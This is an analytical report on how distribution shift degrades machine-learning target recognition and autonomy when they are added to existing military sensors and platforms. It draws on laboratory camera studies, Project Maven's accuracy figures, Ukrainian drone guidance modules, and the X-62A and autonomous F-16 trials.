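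The calculation is a harsher test than most real uses, because successive video frames show the same object and a tracking program can use the other frames to correct one bad one. Lohn also points out that engineers can build a reliable system from less reliable components if those components fail independently. Distribution shift makes failures less independent, because fog, for example, degrades every frame and every camera at the same time.

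### What newer models have changed

Newer models lose less accuracy when conditions change. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, the paper that introduced Lens, tested ResNet-50, one of Lohn's five networks, alongside later models. The researchers printed 1,000 photographs and photographed the prints in six lighting conditions. On the original photographs, ResNet-50 was right 86.0 per cent of the time and DINOv2-g, a much larger model, 94.7 per cent. On the new pictures taken with automatic exposure, ResNet-50 fell to 17.6 per cent and DINOv2-g to 62.8 per cent.

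Size does not explain all of the improvement. A version of ResNet-50 trained with artificially distorted images scored 36.2 per cent on the new pictures, about twice the score of the ordinary version with the same number of parameters. DINOv2-g has about 42 times as many parameters, so an older mission computer might have room only for ResNet-50. The platform could not then run the most robust models, even if its sensor were good enough.

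In *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks* (2026), Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues repeated the experiment with 20 of the same photographs. They made new prints, used a different camera and compared four set-ups that differed in print size and zoom. With automatic exposure, ResNet-50 scored between 20 and 71 per cent depending on the set-up, and DINOv2-g between 89 and 95 per cent. DINOv2-g led in every set-up, by 24 to 69 percentage points. A published loss of accuracy therefore depends heavily on how the researchers set up the test.

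The retest also casts doubt on Lens. In the original experiment, Lens, which chooses the camera settings that make the model most confident, averaged 59.8 per cent accuracy across 12 models, against 34.2 per cent for automatic exposure. In all four of Yuan and colleagues' set-ups, automatic exposure beat Lens by 0.6 to 1.6 points. In a small trial with four physical replicas (a dog, two cars and a frog) under three kinds of lighting, automatic exposure scored 62.5 per cent and Lens 51.4 per cent.

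Yuan and colleagues suspect that in the original experiment the camera may have set its exposure for the white page around each small print, which left the print too dark. They could not confirm this without the uncropped pictures. Better camera control could still help a great deal, since choosing the best setting for each picture and model in hindsight would have given 79 to 96 per cent on their prints. But that setting is hard to find without knowing the right answer, and the model's confidence was a poor guide. *Measurement Plasticity* (2025), which adapts camera settings for models that combine images and text, uses the same two collections of images as the Lens paper, so its results need a similar retest.

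### One model on several cameras

An armed force that installs one model across a mixed fleet will feed it pictures from several kinds of camera. In *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*, Cidon, Pergament and colleagues (2020) studied this problem with phones. They mounted five different phones in a darkened room and used each to photograph the same pictures of bottles, purses and backpacks on a computer screen, then ran all the photographs through one small classifier, MobileNetV2, with its parameters fixed.

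The model's accuracy was similar on every phone's photographs, between 59 and 64 per cent. But for 14 to 17 per cent of the pictures, it was right on at least one phone's photograph and wrong on another's. Two aircraft could likewise pass an acceptance test with equal scores and then label the same vehicle differently, which would confuse anyone who combined their reports.

Some of this disagreement arises without any change of camera. In one case, an untouched phone took two photographs moments apart, and the classifier labelled one "water bottle" and the other "bubble". But labels conflicted much less often between photographs from a single phone model than between photographs from different phone models.

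Cidon and colleagues then changed one stage of the process at a time:

| Stage changed | Pictures with conflicting answers |
|---|---|
| JPEG compression at three quality levels | 7.6% |
| Four file formats | 9.7% |
| Two programs for processing raw images | 14.1% |
| Five phones' processors and operating systems | 0.64% |

The processors probably caused none of the conflicts. The few in the last row appeared to come from differences in how the phones decoded JPEG files, and they disappeared when the researchers used another format. Changing the compression quality altered accuracy by only half a point, so an ordinary accuracy test would have missed nearly all of its effect.

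These results support the concern that an older platform's image processing can cause errors in a model trained on other images. They do not show how much each stage contributes on a real phone. Phone makers do not give access to all of their processing, so Cidon and colleagues used two desktop programs, ImageMagick and Adobe Photoshop, as substitutes. The effects overlap, so the percentages cannot be added together. The model's parameters were identical on every phone, so the low figure for processors does not apply to models that engineers have shrunk to fit a slower computer.

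Converting raw images from the Samsung phone and the iPhone in the same way, instead of relying on each phone's own processing, reduced conflicts by an average of only 11.5 per cent. Retraining helped more. A model retrained in the ordinary way on Samsung photographs gave conflicting answers on 7.2 per cent of pictures. Training it to treat matching Samsung and iPhone photographs alike reduced this to 3.9 per cent. Using only ten iPhone photographs of each kind of object, or about 50 in total, reduced it to 4.2 per cent, about nine-tenths of the same improvement. If the same held for military sensors, a retrofit might need only a small set of recordings from its host platform to remove much of the disagreement.

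The 2.1-point shortfall in the Sony and Nikon test in *UniISP* probably understates how much changing cameras hurts performance, because the same software's best results were on Nikon images when it had been trained on Nikon images.

All of these tests used visible-light cameras. Radar images depend on viewing angle and thermal images on the time of day, so the percentages for phones can't be used to estimate those for radar or thermal sensors. Researchers could test both kinds of sensor the same way, by recording the same targets with two sensors and counting the conflicting answers.

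### Data that go out of date

Distribution shift can also affect a model whose host platform never changes. *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters* (Steier, Van Hegewald and colleagues, 2024), a study by the research organisation RAND for the US Air Force, examined data for two cybersecurity tasks, detecting network intrusions and identifying malware. It found that shift affects both, and that the age of training data matters as well as its quality. Developers who discard old records to keep the training data current have fewer examples left, which limits how good the model can be.

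Help Net Security's *Malware detectors trained on one dataset often stumble on another* (2026) describes a related experiment. Researchers trained detectors on some public collections of Windows programs and tested them on others. They used one standard format for the data from all six collections, but the detectors still often performed poorly on programs from an unfamiliar collection. The same problem would arise on a new computer with a well-designed interface.

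Steier and colleagues recommend dividing a dataset into segments to estimate how quickly it loses its value. For example, a developer could train a model on January's records and test it on those of each later month. The rate at which performance declines gives the model's likely shelf life, the time before it needs complete retraining. Suppose a detector catches 95 per cent of intrusions at first and two percentage points fewer each month, and its users require at least 85 per cent. Its shelf life is five months. On a host that accepts new software once a year, the detector would spend seven months of each year below the required standard. With monthly updates, it would stay well above that standard. In this invented case, the host's update schedule determines how much harm the decay does, although the host does not cause the decay.

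They also recommend standard statistical tests, such as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, to detect shift or confirm it. The test takes one measurement, such as the length of a network connection. F_p(x) is the share of training values no greater than x, and F_q(x) is the same share in newer data. The test finds the largest difference between the two:

D = max |F_p(x) − F_q(x)|

D is 0 if the two sets of values match and 1 if they do not overlap at all. The test takes little work because it does not need labels for the new data. But it can miss changes in how measurements relate to each other, and it cannot detect concept shift.

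### Designing the sensor and the model together

Some researchers have designed a camera and a model together and compared the result with a model trained for an ordinary camera. This is the nearest laboratory test of whether purpose-built systems do better. In *JOCA*, Yan, Bryson and Dansereau (2025) designed a car's camera for detecting objects such as vehicles and pedestrians. In a driving simulator, a search program tried 350 designs, varying the camera's position, focal length and image sensor (chosen from 43 commercial products), while the researchers trained the detector and a second network that controlled the exposure. For comparison, they trained the same kinds of network with two off-the-shelf cameras in a position taken from an existing research car.

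They scored each system by mean average precision, which measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how accurately a detector finds objects and places boxes around them. They then repeated the experiment with real photographs from Waymo, the self-driving car company, but simulated the different image sensors, the noise and the blur. The table gives results for the better of the two ordinary cameras in the simulator and for the single ordinary camera in the Waymo test.

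| Condition | Simulator, ordinary camera | Simulator, joint design | Waymo, ordinary camera | Waymo, joint design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.318 | 0.325 | 0.316 | 0.331 |
| 10 times the noise | 0.286 | 0.296 | 0.303 | 0.322 |
| 20 times the noise | 0.276 | 0.289 | 0.272 | 0.319 |
| Twice the motion blur | 0.297 | 0.300 | 0.304 | 0.316 |
| 4 times the motion blur | 0.271 | 0.303 | 0.269 | 0.317 |

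The joint design performed better in every comparison, by small margins in normal conditions and larger ones under strong noise or blur. This is partly because larger pixels collect more light, which allows a shorter exposure and so reduces motion blur.

However, Yan and colleagues produced a new design for each condition. In the simulator, the search chose pixels 2.4 micrometres wide for normal conditions and 5.86 micrometres wide for ten times the noise. The results show that joint design helps when engineers know in advance how harsh the conditions will be. To measure brittleness, the researchers would have had to test the camera and detector designed for normal conditions, unchanged, in the noisy and blurred ones.

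Another of their tests favours retrofit. They trained a detector on pictures from 350 random camera designs, froze it, and then designed a camera and exposure control around it. This system scored 0.233 in normal simulated conditions, far below the 0.318 of an ordinary camera with a detector trained for it. Designing the camera as well as training the detector raised the score only to 0.325. In normal conditions, training the detector for its camera therefore mattered much more than customising the camera. A retrofit may get most of the benefit if its developers can train on pictures from the existing platform's camera, and a new aircraft may miss that benefit if it carries an unadapted model from elsewhere.

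Designing only some parts of a system together can give worse results than using an ordinary camera. Yan and colleagues designed the camera and the detector together but used a conventional exposure program, which aims for medium brightness, and their system scored 0.303.

To find out which parts of a camera are worth redesigning, Khan and Gauch (2026), in *Beyond Bayer*, simulated a camera that feeds a network which labels every pixel of a driving scene. They measured how well the labelled areas overlapped with the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. Optimising the colours that the sensor's filters pass during training raised the score from 0.604 to 0.621 on ordinary street scenes. Optimising the lens as well gave a score 0.020 lower than using learned filters with a perfectly sharp lens.

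They explain the loss with information theory. If the scene and the noise follow a standard statistical model, the information that a recording y carries about a scene x is

I(y; x) = ½ ∫ log(1 + |h(ω)|² S_x(ω) / S_n(ω)) dω

Here ω is the fineness of detail, S_x(ω) and S_n(ω) are the strengths of the scene and the noise at that fineness, and |h(ω)| is the share of the scene's contrast that the lens passes on. An ordinary lens cannot increase contrast, so |h(ω)| is at most 1, and the information is greatest when the lens adds no blur. No network, however large, can restore information that the recording has lost.

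The evidence for this is narrower than the theory. No real lens is perfectly sharp, and the formula measures information, not accuracy. Khan and Gauch also tested scenes with fog, darkness, rain and snow, where the learned filter scored 0.688, compared with 0.665 for the fixed camera. But the fixed camera's score came from an earlier version of their simulation, so the gain is only a rough indication. In that earlier version, the design that included the lens scored 0.691, more than the filter alone. Khan and Gauch advise leaving the lens alone, but *Learning to Sense for Driving* (2025) reports cleaner outlines as learned optics were added. Its evidence for blurred and noisy scenes consists of example images.

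Noise can also reduce the benefit of joint design. According to *End-to-End Optimization of Incoherent Imaging for Classification Under Detector-Limited Readout* (2026), the advantage of specially designed optics over an ordinary lens shrinks as the detector becomes noisier. In Yan and colleagues' experiments, however, the advantage grew with noise, probably because their search could switch to a sensor with larger pixels, which is impossible when only the optics can be changed.

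Joint design can also create a new dependence. *Advantages of Broadband Metalenses for Generalizable Image Classification* (2025) optimised a lens for one sensor resolution and one network, then froze the lens and retrained only the network, for other resolutions and other types of network. The lens's advantage over a conventional design varied, and in some cases it shrank or reversed. A purpose-built sensor may outlast several generations of software, and later networks would then have to work with optics designed for a network no longer in use.

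### How often conditions change in service

A laboratory can measure the error rate e_k in each condition k, such as clear weather or fog. The error rate in service also depends on w_k, the share of inputs that arrive in that condition:

ε = Σ w_k e_k

Researchers choose how often each condition appears in an experiment. Lohn tested every strength of blur on the same thousand images, but a patrol aircraft might meet the strongest blur once a year or every morning. He writes that certifiers have to estimate both how often a system will meet unfamiliar inputs and how unfamiliar those inputs will be. Where certifiers cannot measure how far inputs differ from the training data, he suggests rough categories, from similar to very different.

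The average also doesn't show how long a condition lasts. Suppose a camera takes ten images a second and fog affects one per cent of them. If the fog comes in patches lasting a second or two, a tracking program can often fill the gaps from clear frames. If it instead lasts for one hour in every hundred, the error rate is the same, but the model has to process 36,000 foggy images in a row and the crew has no working detector for that hour.

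Conditions also occur together. Lohn tested ten kinds of degradation separately at ten strengths each, which took 100 altered sets of images. Testing every pair at every combination of strengths would take 4,500 sets, and a dusk flight through rain combines at least three kinds of degradation. To decide which combinations to test and how much weight to give each, developers need records of where the host has operated and what its sensors captured there.

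## Military reports: target recognition added to existing sensors

Laboratory tests cannot show how models perform on military sensors in service. Armed forces publish few of their own test results, so the public record consists mostly of officers' remarks, journalists' interviews and manufacturers' claims.

### A US Air Force test with three changes at once

In December 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program did well with data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. When it then received data from another sensor, used to look for several missiles from almost directly overhead, it was right about 25 per cent of the time, but its confidence was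 90 per cent. Simpson called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data, not the algorithm.

The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, though Defense One describes the change as "a subtle tweak", a phrase that Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Radar Sweep* (2021) repeated on 13 December. Simpson described only two of the eight possible combinations, so his figures don't show how much of the loss came from the angle, the new sensor or having several missiles in view.

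"Right 25 per cent of the time" is also ambiguous when an image contains several missiles, because Simpson did not say whether he was counting missiles or images. If each image contains four missiles and the program finds one, it has found 25 per cent of the missiles but has correctly flagged every image.

The Air Force published no method with his remarks. Defense One says the program performed well with the first sensor but gives no score for it, and does not report the sample size or the list of possible answers. A score of 25 per cent would be compatible with a true rate of about 11 to 47 per cent if the test used 20 examples, or about 23 to 27 per cent if it used 2,000. If the program was choosing among four equally common types of missile, 25 per cent would be no better than guessing.

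The model's reported confidence is more troubling than its accuracy. A well-calibrated model that reports 90 per cent confidence is right about 90 times in 100, but this one was right about 25 times. An operator who trusted only answers above, say, 80 per cent confidence would probably have accepted most of the mistakes. Such overconfidence makes errors hard to notice, but it is a fault in the model and would remain if the model were installed on a new aircraft.

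Air Force Times wrote in 2026 that the program scored 25 per cent "in real conditions", but the original Defense One report mentions only a test. The test is evidence about moving a model between sensors. Defense One doesn't name the aircraft or give the age of either sensor, so the test may or may not have involved an older platform.

Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy pilot, told Defense One that brittleness arises when training data contain too many images of one type and too few of others. Developers of driverless cars can collect more pictures, but armed forces may have plenty of overhead imagery and few pictures of Russian or Chinese missiles from other angles. Some researchers therefore generate artificial images.

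### Project Maven's first deployment

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in April 2017 to find objects in drone video, because its drones were recording far more than analysts could watch. The drones that supplied the video included the small ScanEagle and the larger Gray Eagle and Reaper (Allen, 2017), all of which were already in service. People labelled more than 150,000 images for the first training sets, and the software reached analysts in early December.

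Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017) reports that the target recognition software ran on the ground computers that received the video. This was the lightest kind of retrofit, with the software added to the analysts' computer system.

A few days into the first trials, which used ScanEagle video, the software correctly identified about 60 per cent of objects, including people, cars and types of building. Just over a week in, it was right about 80 per cent of the time. The team revised the model six times in about eight days. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who directed the project, said the training video came from parts of the Middle East that looked different from the new area, which had more scrub, fewer buildings, and animals that did not appear in some of the training video. For this reason, he considered retraining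 in the first five days of a deployment essential.

The improvement fits his explanation, but it didn't come from a controlled test. Government Executive reports no score from before the deployment, so the accuracy lost in the move is unknown. It is also unclear whether the team scored every version on the same video. If the drone filmed easier scenes in the second week, accuracy would have risen without any retraining.

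Even so, the quick revisions suggest that an old platform need not delay repairs. The team could replace the model without changing the drone or its flight software. A model on the drone's own computer, where the project hoped to put later versions, might have taken longer to change.

Allen wrote in 2017 that analysts strongly praised the software, but later accounts of the first deployment are much less favourable. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reviews a book on Maven by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson. She found that Maven's first users, special operations troops in Somalia, thought it useless and disconnected it. They later went back to it and found it sometimes helpful, but more than half of its detections were still wrong. Government Executive placed the 2017 trials in the Middle East, so the two accounts may describe different deployments.

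They may also measure different things. Like the ship classifier in the strait, Maven could have found most of the real objects even though most of its marks were wrong. A project manager could then truthfully report that it found most objects, while an analyst complained about the false alarms.

Some of the analysts' complaints did not concern distribution shift. In Hendrix's interview *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026), Manson explained that the software analysed each frame of video separately, so its marks flickered on and off. It also marked everything it recognised, whether or not the analysts cared. Texas Public Radio's *The secret campaign within the Pentagon to bring AI into combat* (2026) includes her examples of misidentification, in which the software labelled trees as people, rocks as buildings and a cloud as a school bus.

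The older computers also caused problems. Manson told Hendrix that the first models did not integrate well with existing systems, and that the team had to satisfy many security safeguards and internal checks before installing anything. She thought it would be much easier now, with cloud computing. This is some of the most direct evidence that an older host makes it harder to add machine learning, but it concerns installation and includes no figure for lost accuracy.

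The team recovered some trust by sending an experienced drone analyst to work beside the users. They also adjusted the display and considered details such as whether a solid blob over a person might hide a weapon on the shoulder. During one live raid, the software marked someone hiding in bushes whom no human had seen. Software that is wrong more often than right can still be useful if it occasionally finds something important and the analysts have time to check.

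Maven is also mixed evidence for the argument that older fleets have an advantage in recorded data. Manson told The Wire China that the team had access to several years of drone footage but could not make it work with current systems. Military volunteers then labelled images so inconsistently that the project turned to commercial companies. Some of the archive must have been usable, however, because Government Executive reported that the first models were trained on thousands of hours of archived video.

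### The Philippines, Ukraine and the 60 per cent figure

The largest reported drops in accuracy came when Maven's models were used in new regions. Manson told The Wire China that models that had become good enough in deserts fell to 30 per cent accuracy or lower in the Philippines, where the background was mostly green and the objects were different. In Ukraine, after Russia's invasion in 2022, detection scores fell to between 10 and 30 per cent. The models failed to recognise tanks and had trouble with objects in snow. They also could not tell intact tanks from ones that had lost their turrets, so the models were useless for assessing damage.

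These failures need different fixes. Snow causes covariate shift, and training on pictures of intact tanks in snow would help. Distinguishing working tanks from wrecked ones requires training examples of wrecked tanks with a separate label.

The US military moved satellites to collect more images, including images of the Russian column on the road to Kyiv, and had suppliers retrain the models. The models' scores began to recover. In Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine*, Manson describes the retraining as happening overnight, but she told The Wire China that the recovery took time. Both could be true, since a training run may take a night while collecting and labelling the images may take weeks. She gives no final score for Ukraine and no starting score for the desert, so the size of the fall and of the recovery is unknown.

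The most widely quoted accuracy figures for Maven, 60 per cent for the software and 84 per cent for people, come from a 2024 Bloomberg report, but later accounts differ on what they measure. An April 2024 Kyiv Independent article, carried by Nordot, applies them to tanks, saying that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time and Maven about 60 per cent, falling to 30 per cent in snow. *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets* applies the same percentages to "objects" and says the people were analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Air Force Times also writes "objects", but refers to bad weather or poor visibility in general rather than snow. If the Kyiv Independent is right, neither percentage measures how well Maven recognises trucks, radars or people.

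In the version about tanks, the software failed on 40 of every 100 tanks in ordinary conditions and 70 in snow, while soldiers failed on 16 in ordinary conditions. None of these retellings gives a figure for soldiers in snow. People also find white-covered vehicles harder to see, so the software's disadvantage in snow could be larger or smaller than the 24 points in ordinary conditions. The percentages leave out false alarms.

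Manson told The Wire China that the Maven team struggled to compare software with people, partly because it had no baseline for human accuracy. The team also argued that the software could search areas too large for any person. In a hypothetical case where tanks are spread evenly, a program that searches 10,000 square kilometres a day and finds 60 per cent of the tanks there would find about 71 times as many as an analyst who searches 100 square kilometres a day and finds 84 per cent. Someone would still have to check everything the program marks.

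The reports from the Philippines and Ukraine point in the same direction as the snow figure. They are not fully independent confirmation, because Manson covered Maven for Bloomberg before writing the book, and her sources may overlap with those for the 2024 report.

### Maven's accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Recent information about Maven concerns its scale more than its accuracy. In *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, Manson (2026) reports that every branch of the US military now uses the Maven Smart System, the platform that grew out of the project and combines more than 150 data feeds. An intelligence official told her that computer vision had raised the number of targets the US could hit from under 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding large language models raised it to 5,000. These numbers don't measure accuracy, because the process can get faster without the model becoming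 more accurate.

In the same excerpt she calls AI "a narrow, faulty tool". Her 2026 interviews describe weaknesses in current models but give no new percentages, and Air Force Times was still quoting the 2024 figures that year, so the 60 per cent figure is best read as a historical result. Suppliers have retrained the models since, so the figure could now be too low for familiar targets but still too high for a region they have never covered.

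The most specific recent evidence concerns ships. According to The Wire China, the US began a large effort in 2023 to collect images of Chinese vessels, and developers later showed General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, a model that could recognise a Chinese destroyer. Manson added that accuracy was still lower than anyone would want, despite the enormous amount of data. A successful demonstration shows that the model can recognise the ship under some conditions, but not how often it does so.

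After a missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, killed at least 168 people on 28 February 2026, members of Congress asked whether Maven had helped select the target. Air Force Times reports that the Pentagon had given no official explanation, but that people briefed on preliminary findings blamed coordinates based on outdated intelligence. If they were right, the error was in a record that still listed the building as part of a military site, and the strike would be little evidence of how well software recognises objects in images.

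Human reviewers may catch few recognition errors when the pace is high. Kraus quotes an officer who described agreeing with the software's conclusions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." GZERO Media (2026) reports that operators increasingly accept results without seeing what the software has found or why. A new display could show this, but it would not give operators more time to read it.

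### Guidance modules on Ukrainian attack drones

Ukrainian companies add guidance modules to small first-person-view (FPV) drones, which pilots normally fly using video from the drone's camera. With what developers call last-mile targeting, the pilot selects an object on the screen, and the software keeps steering towards it if jamming cuts the link. One company's vision module costs roughly $70, according to the Kyiv Independent. A complete drone with the same company's TFL-1 module costs $448, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Just Put AI Into Its FPV Drones and They’re Already Winning*.

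The pilot does the hardest part of recognition by choosing the target. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* likewise finds that such systems typically do not search for, select and attack targets entirely on their own. Operators of Russia's Tyuvik drone also choose the targets first, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. The Kyiv Independent calls the Ukrainian software fairly simple machine vision. Some modules may contain little or no machine learning, because a tracker can follow a patch of pixels without having learned what a tank looks like.

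The usual claim is that guidance raises the hit rate to about 80 per cent. One source is a Ukrainian official, cited by The Christian Science Monitor, who predicted that rate to Reuters in July 2024. He put the rate without guidance at 30 to 50 per cent for most units and as low as 10 per cent for new pilots, mainly because of jamming. Euromaidan Press (2025), summarising a *Forbes* report, attributes a claim of 80 per cent to developers, who sell drones, and adds that a National Guard drone commander who had tested the technology reported mixed results.

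Breaking Defense (2025) instead reports an estimate that guided drones are three or four times as likely to hit as remotely controlled ones. If guided drones hit 80 per cent of the time, remotely controlled ones would hit 20 to 27 per cent of the time, which is lower than the official's figure for most units. By his figures, guidance would multiply the hit rate by only 1.6 to 2.7 for those units, and by eight for the weakest beginners.

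Most of the improvement could come from resistance to jamming. If jamming stops a share j of the drones and the rest hit with probability a, the overall hit rate is

h = (1 − j)a

Euromaidan Press reports that jamming brings down at least half of FPV drones before they reach the target. If jamming stops half (j = 0.5) and 80 per cent of the rest hit (a = 0.8), the overall hit rate is 40 per cent, within the official's range. A module that prevented all losses to jamming would raise it to 80 per cent, even if it steered no better than the pilot. The added software makes an existing drone less brittle in one respect, because the drone keeps working when jamming blocks remote control.

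The hit rate also depends on what developers count. If a unit launches 100 drones, 50 of them lock on to a target and 40 hit, the rate is 80 per cent of locks but 40 per cent of launches. Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians* reports that Ukraine contracted about 10,000 AI-guided drones in 2024, under 0.5 per cent of the total. If these went to the most skilled units, or if pilots saved them for easy targets, comparing their hit rate with that of other drones would exaggerate the benefit of AI guidance. A pilot told Reuters in November 2025 that he could not have hit an apparent tank 20 kilometres away without AI guidance, which makes the benefit believable but does not establish a hit rate.

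An overall hit rate also doesn't show how well guidance works in fog, in darkness or over changed terrain. If pilots don't fly in fog, the statistics leave out the failures that fog would cause. One manufacturer does describe a problem with camouflage. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the drone company Aero Center, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because the rest are hidden. This is compatible with the 80 per cent claim, because finding a camouflaged vehicle is harder than following one that a pilot has already selected.

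UNITED24 Media reports that software updates to the TFL-1 module take minutes, and Euromaidan Press quotes an analyst saying that models trained on small datasets are easier and cheaper to update. This suggests that a component added to a cheap drone with interchangeable parts may be quicker to correct than one built into an expensive new aircraft.

### No matching purpose-built system

These cases strongly support the claim that learned models lose accuracy under distribution shift. The drop in accuracy in the Air Force test and Maven's troubles in the Philippines and in Ukrainian snow agree with the laboratory results, although none of them isolates a cause. The cases only suggest that older platforms expose models to more shift or make it harder to correct, because no one in these accounts tested a purpose-built system on the same targets in the same conditions.

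The closest case to such a comparison is the effort to put Maven's ship-recognition models on new autonomous drones. In the interview with Bateman, Manson says that target recognition on these drones "has not been successful". Software arrived late, each type of drone needed its own integration, and some manufacturers preferred their own models. The drones were new, but the Maven models came from elsewhere, so this failure isn't evidence against AI-native design either. On drone boats with a single camera, a drop of spray on the lens could interrupt tracking. Manson told The Wire China that a boat with several lenses would be less vulnerable, and navies could add cameras to older boats too.

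## Trials of converted and purpose-built autonomous vehicles

Armed forces have tested both converted and purpose-built autonomous vehicles, so these trials come closer to a comparison of the two approaches than the reports on target recognition do. Most accounts come from the manufacturers and military units involved, which usually report that a vehicle completed a task but seldom how often it failed or in what conditions.

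### The X-62A and live infrared data

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16D that General Dynamics and the research company Calspan converted into a research aircraft for the US Air Force Test Pilot School. It first flew in 1992. According to Soha's *X-62 VISTA điều khiển bằng AI thực hiện thành công 27 vụ*, engineers can program it to handle like other aircraft, and a later upgrade lets them swap autonomy programs between flights. A test pilot on board can switch the program off at any time.

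The X-62A is an unusual retrofit. The airframe is old, but its designers meant for others to change its control software, so developers have much of the access expected from a new aircraft. Results from it may not carry over to an ordinary F-16.

AI agents made 12 flights in the X-62A in December 2022, simulating close and long-range combat while staying inside set airspace boundaries. In 2023 it fought mock dogfights against an ordinary F-16 flown by a human. Soha reports that in 21 test flights the two aircraft came within about 600 metres of each other at a combined speed of about 1,900 km/h. This was demanding flying, but the figures don't include how often the agent won or the safety pilot took over.

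Test flights like these typically use simulated sensor data. New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors* explains that the "target" may exist only as a data file, because engineers want to study one problem at a time. A simulation can give an agent the target's exact position, which no real sensor does.

In April 2026 the school used a real target in a series of flights called HAVE HEAT. An infrared sensor in a pod on the X-62A tracked a crewed T-38 training jet and passed the data to an agent, which steered the X-62A into position for an intercept. Lockheed Martin made both the pod and the agent, and its *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 such intercepts in eight flights. The school's statement, in EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, confirms that agents used live infrared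 data to intercept a target but does not include a count.

Moving from simulated to live data can cause covariate shift. A passive infrared sensor measures the direction of a heat source but not its distance, and an error in direction matters more at long range. At 40 kilometres, an error of a tenth of a degree places the target about 70 metres to one side. An agent trained only on exact positions might turn sharply each time the estimate jumped. The 27 intercepts suggest either that the agent tolerated such errors or that its training simulations already contained them. To measure any loss of performance, the school would have to compare the same intercepts flown with simulated and live data.

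The agent's task was also narrower than recognising a target in an image. New Atlas describes the agent's input as target-tracking data, so the pod's software had apparently picked out the T-38 before the agent received the data. Cloud could still have hidden the jet and interrupted the track, but the agent did not have to distinguish between aircraft types. The test therefore provides little evidence of whether a recognition model like Maven's would work with the same pod.

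Lockheed Martin calls the system reliable but does not report the number of attempts, the weather, how hard the T-38 manoeuvred or how often the pilot intervened. Even a perfect score would leave much uncertainty. If an agent fails on each attempt with probability p, and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding 27 times in a row is

(1 − p)²⁷

If the attempts were independent, a system with a failure rate of about 10.5 per cent would still have a 5 per cent chance of succeeding in all 27. By the usual statistical standard, the result is therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to about 10 per cent. If the day's weather affected every attempt in a flight alike, it would be safer to count the eight flights instead of the 27 attempts, which would raise the limit to about 31 per cent. Both limits apply only to conditions like those of the test.

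At the same time, the school ran tests called HAVE HOLIDAYS on the aircraft's open-architecture computer. Engineers installed an outside supplier's agent and tested rules that stop an agent from breaking limits set by its users. According to EIN Presswire, the combined team finished all ground testing for both programmes within three months. This suggests that an old aircraft with the right computer can accept new software quickly.

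The school now plans to add a new radar, other sensors, more computing capacity and a modern data link. The upgrade will change the agents' inputs, because a radar measures distance directly and makes different errors from an infrared pod. The school could fly one unchanged agent before and after the upgrade to measure how much a new sensor affects the agent on the same airframe.

### How the VENOM kit connects to an F-16

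VENOM, the Air Force and DARPA programme behind the AI-controlled F-16 flights of July 2026, fits a kit to standard fleet aircraft. The kit's interface sends data from the F-16's mission systems to the AI agent, which chooses an action, and then passes the agent's command to the flight controls.

An F-16 already moves its control surfaces by electronic command, but the pilot normally sets the engine's thrust by hand. Engineers therefore added an auto-throttle. King explains in *Autonomous F-16 program advances with modifications, simulations* that this lets the agent control both the surfaces and the thrust. Valpiani told DARPA that the team had also automated the sensors, which suggests that the agent can direct them as well as read their output.

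The agent cannot alter the jet's core software. If that software filters radar returns or combines several measurements into one track, the agent has to work with the result. DARPA's announcement does not mention access to raw sensor signals, so the kit may be unable to recover information that the older processing discards. The separation also helps the agent's developers, because they can assume that the core software, which has been in service for years, will keep behaving as it did before the conversion.

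King reports that engineers planned software and hardware tests before the flights. The software tests were to check that the agent could communicate with the aircraft's systems. The hardware tests, in an F-16 simulator, were to confirm that no command from the agent could push the jet past its flight limits or endanger the pilot. Such limits, like the pilot's switch, reduce the harm from a bad command but do not improve the agent's decisions. An agent that misjudges an opponent's position can still turn the wrong way within the flight limits.

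Developers have trained the agents in simulated combat since 2024, first one against one and then two against two, both within and beyond visual range. Major Trent McMullen, who worked on the programme at Eglin Air Force Base, told King that engineers could run one scenario 1,000 times and study how the agent's decisions varied. If an agent won half of 1,000 runs, the standard error of its win rate would be

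√(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) ≈ 0.016

or about 1.6 percentage points. This covers only chance variation inside the simulator. If the simulated radar loses track of targets less often than the real one, all 1,000 runs contain the same mistake, and more runs will not reveal it.

Much less has been published about the flight results. DVIDS reports that test pilots first flew the modified jets in June to check that they worked safely with the new equipment. The Air Force and DARPA have not published a score, the number of interventions or a list of weather conditions for the July flights with an agent. Valpiani said that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI performs in war and how far people can trust it.

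The next stage will depend more on the host platform. Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* reports that AI systems now routinely fly mock dogfights within visual range, and that combat beyond visual range comes next. At longer distances, an agent must use radar and data links to locate its opponent. If an older sensor or link provides less accurate data than the agent's simulations did, the difference should show up first in these longer-range trials. Shephard's *AI-controlled F-16s advance towards autonomous multi-aircraft operations in US* reports that DARPA also plans to move from single aircraft to several flying together, which adds data from other jets to each agent's inputs.

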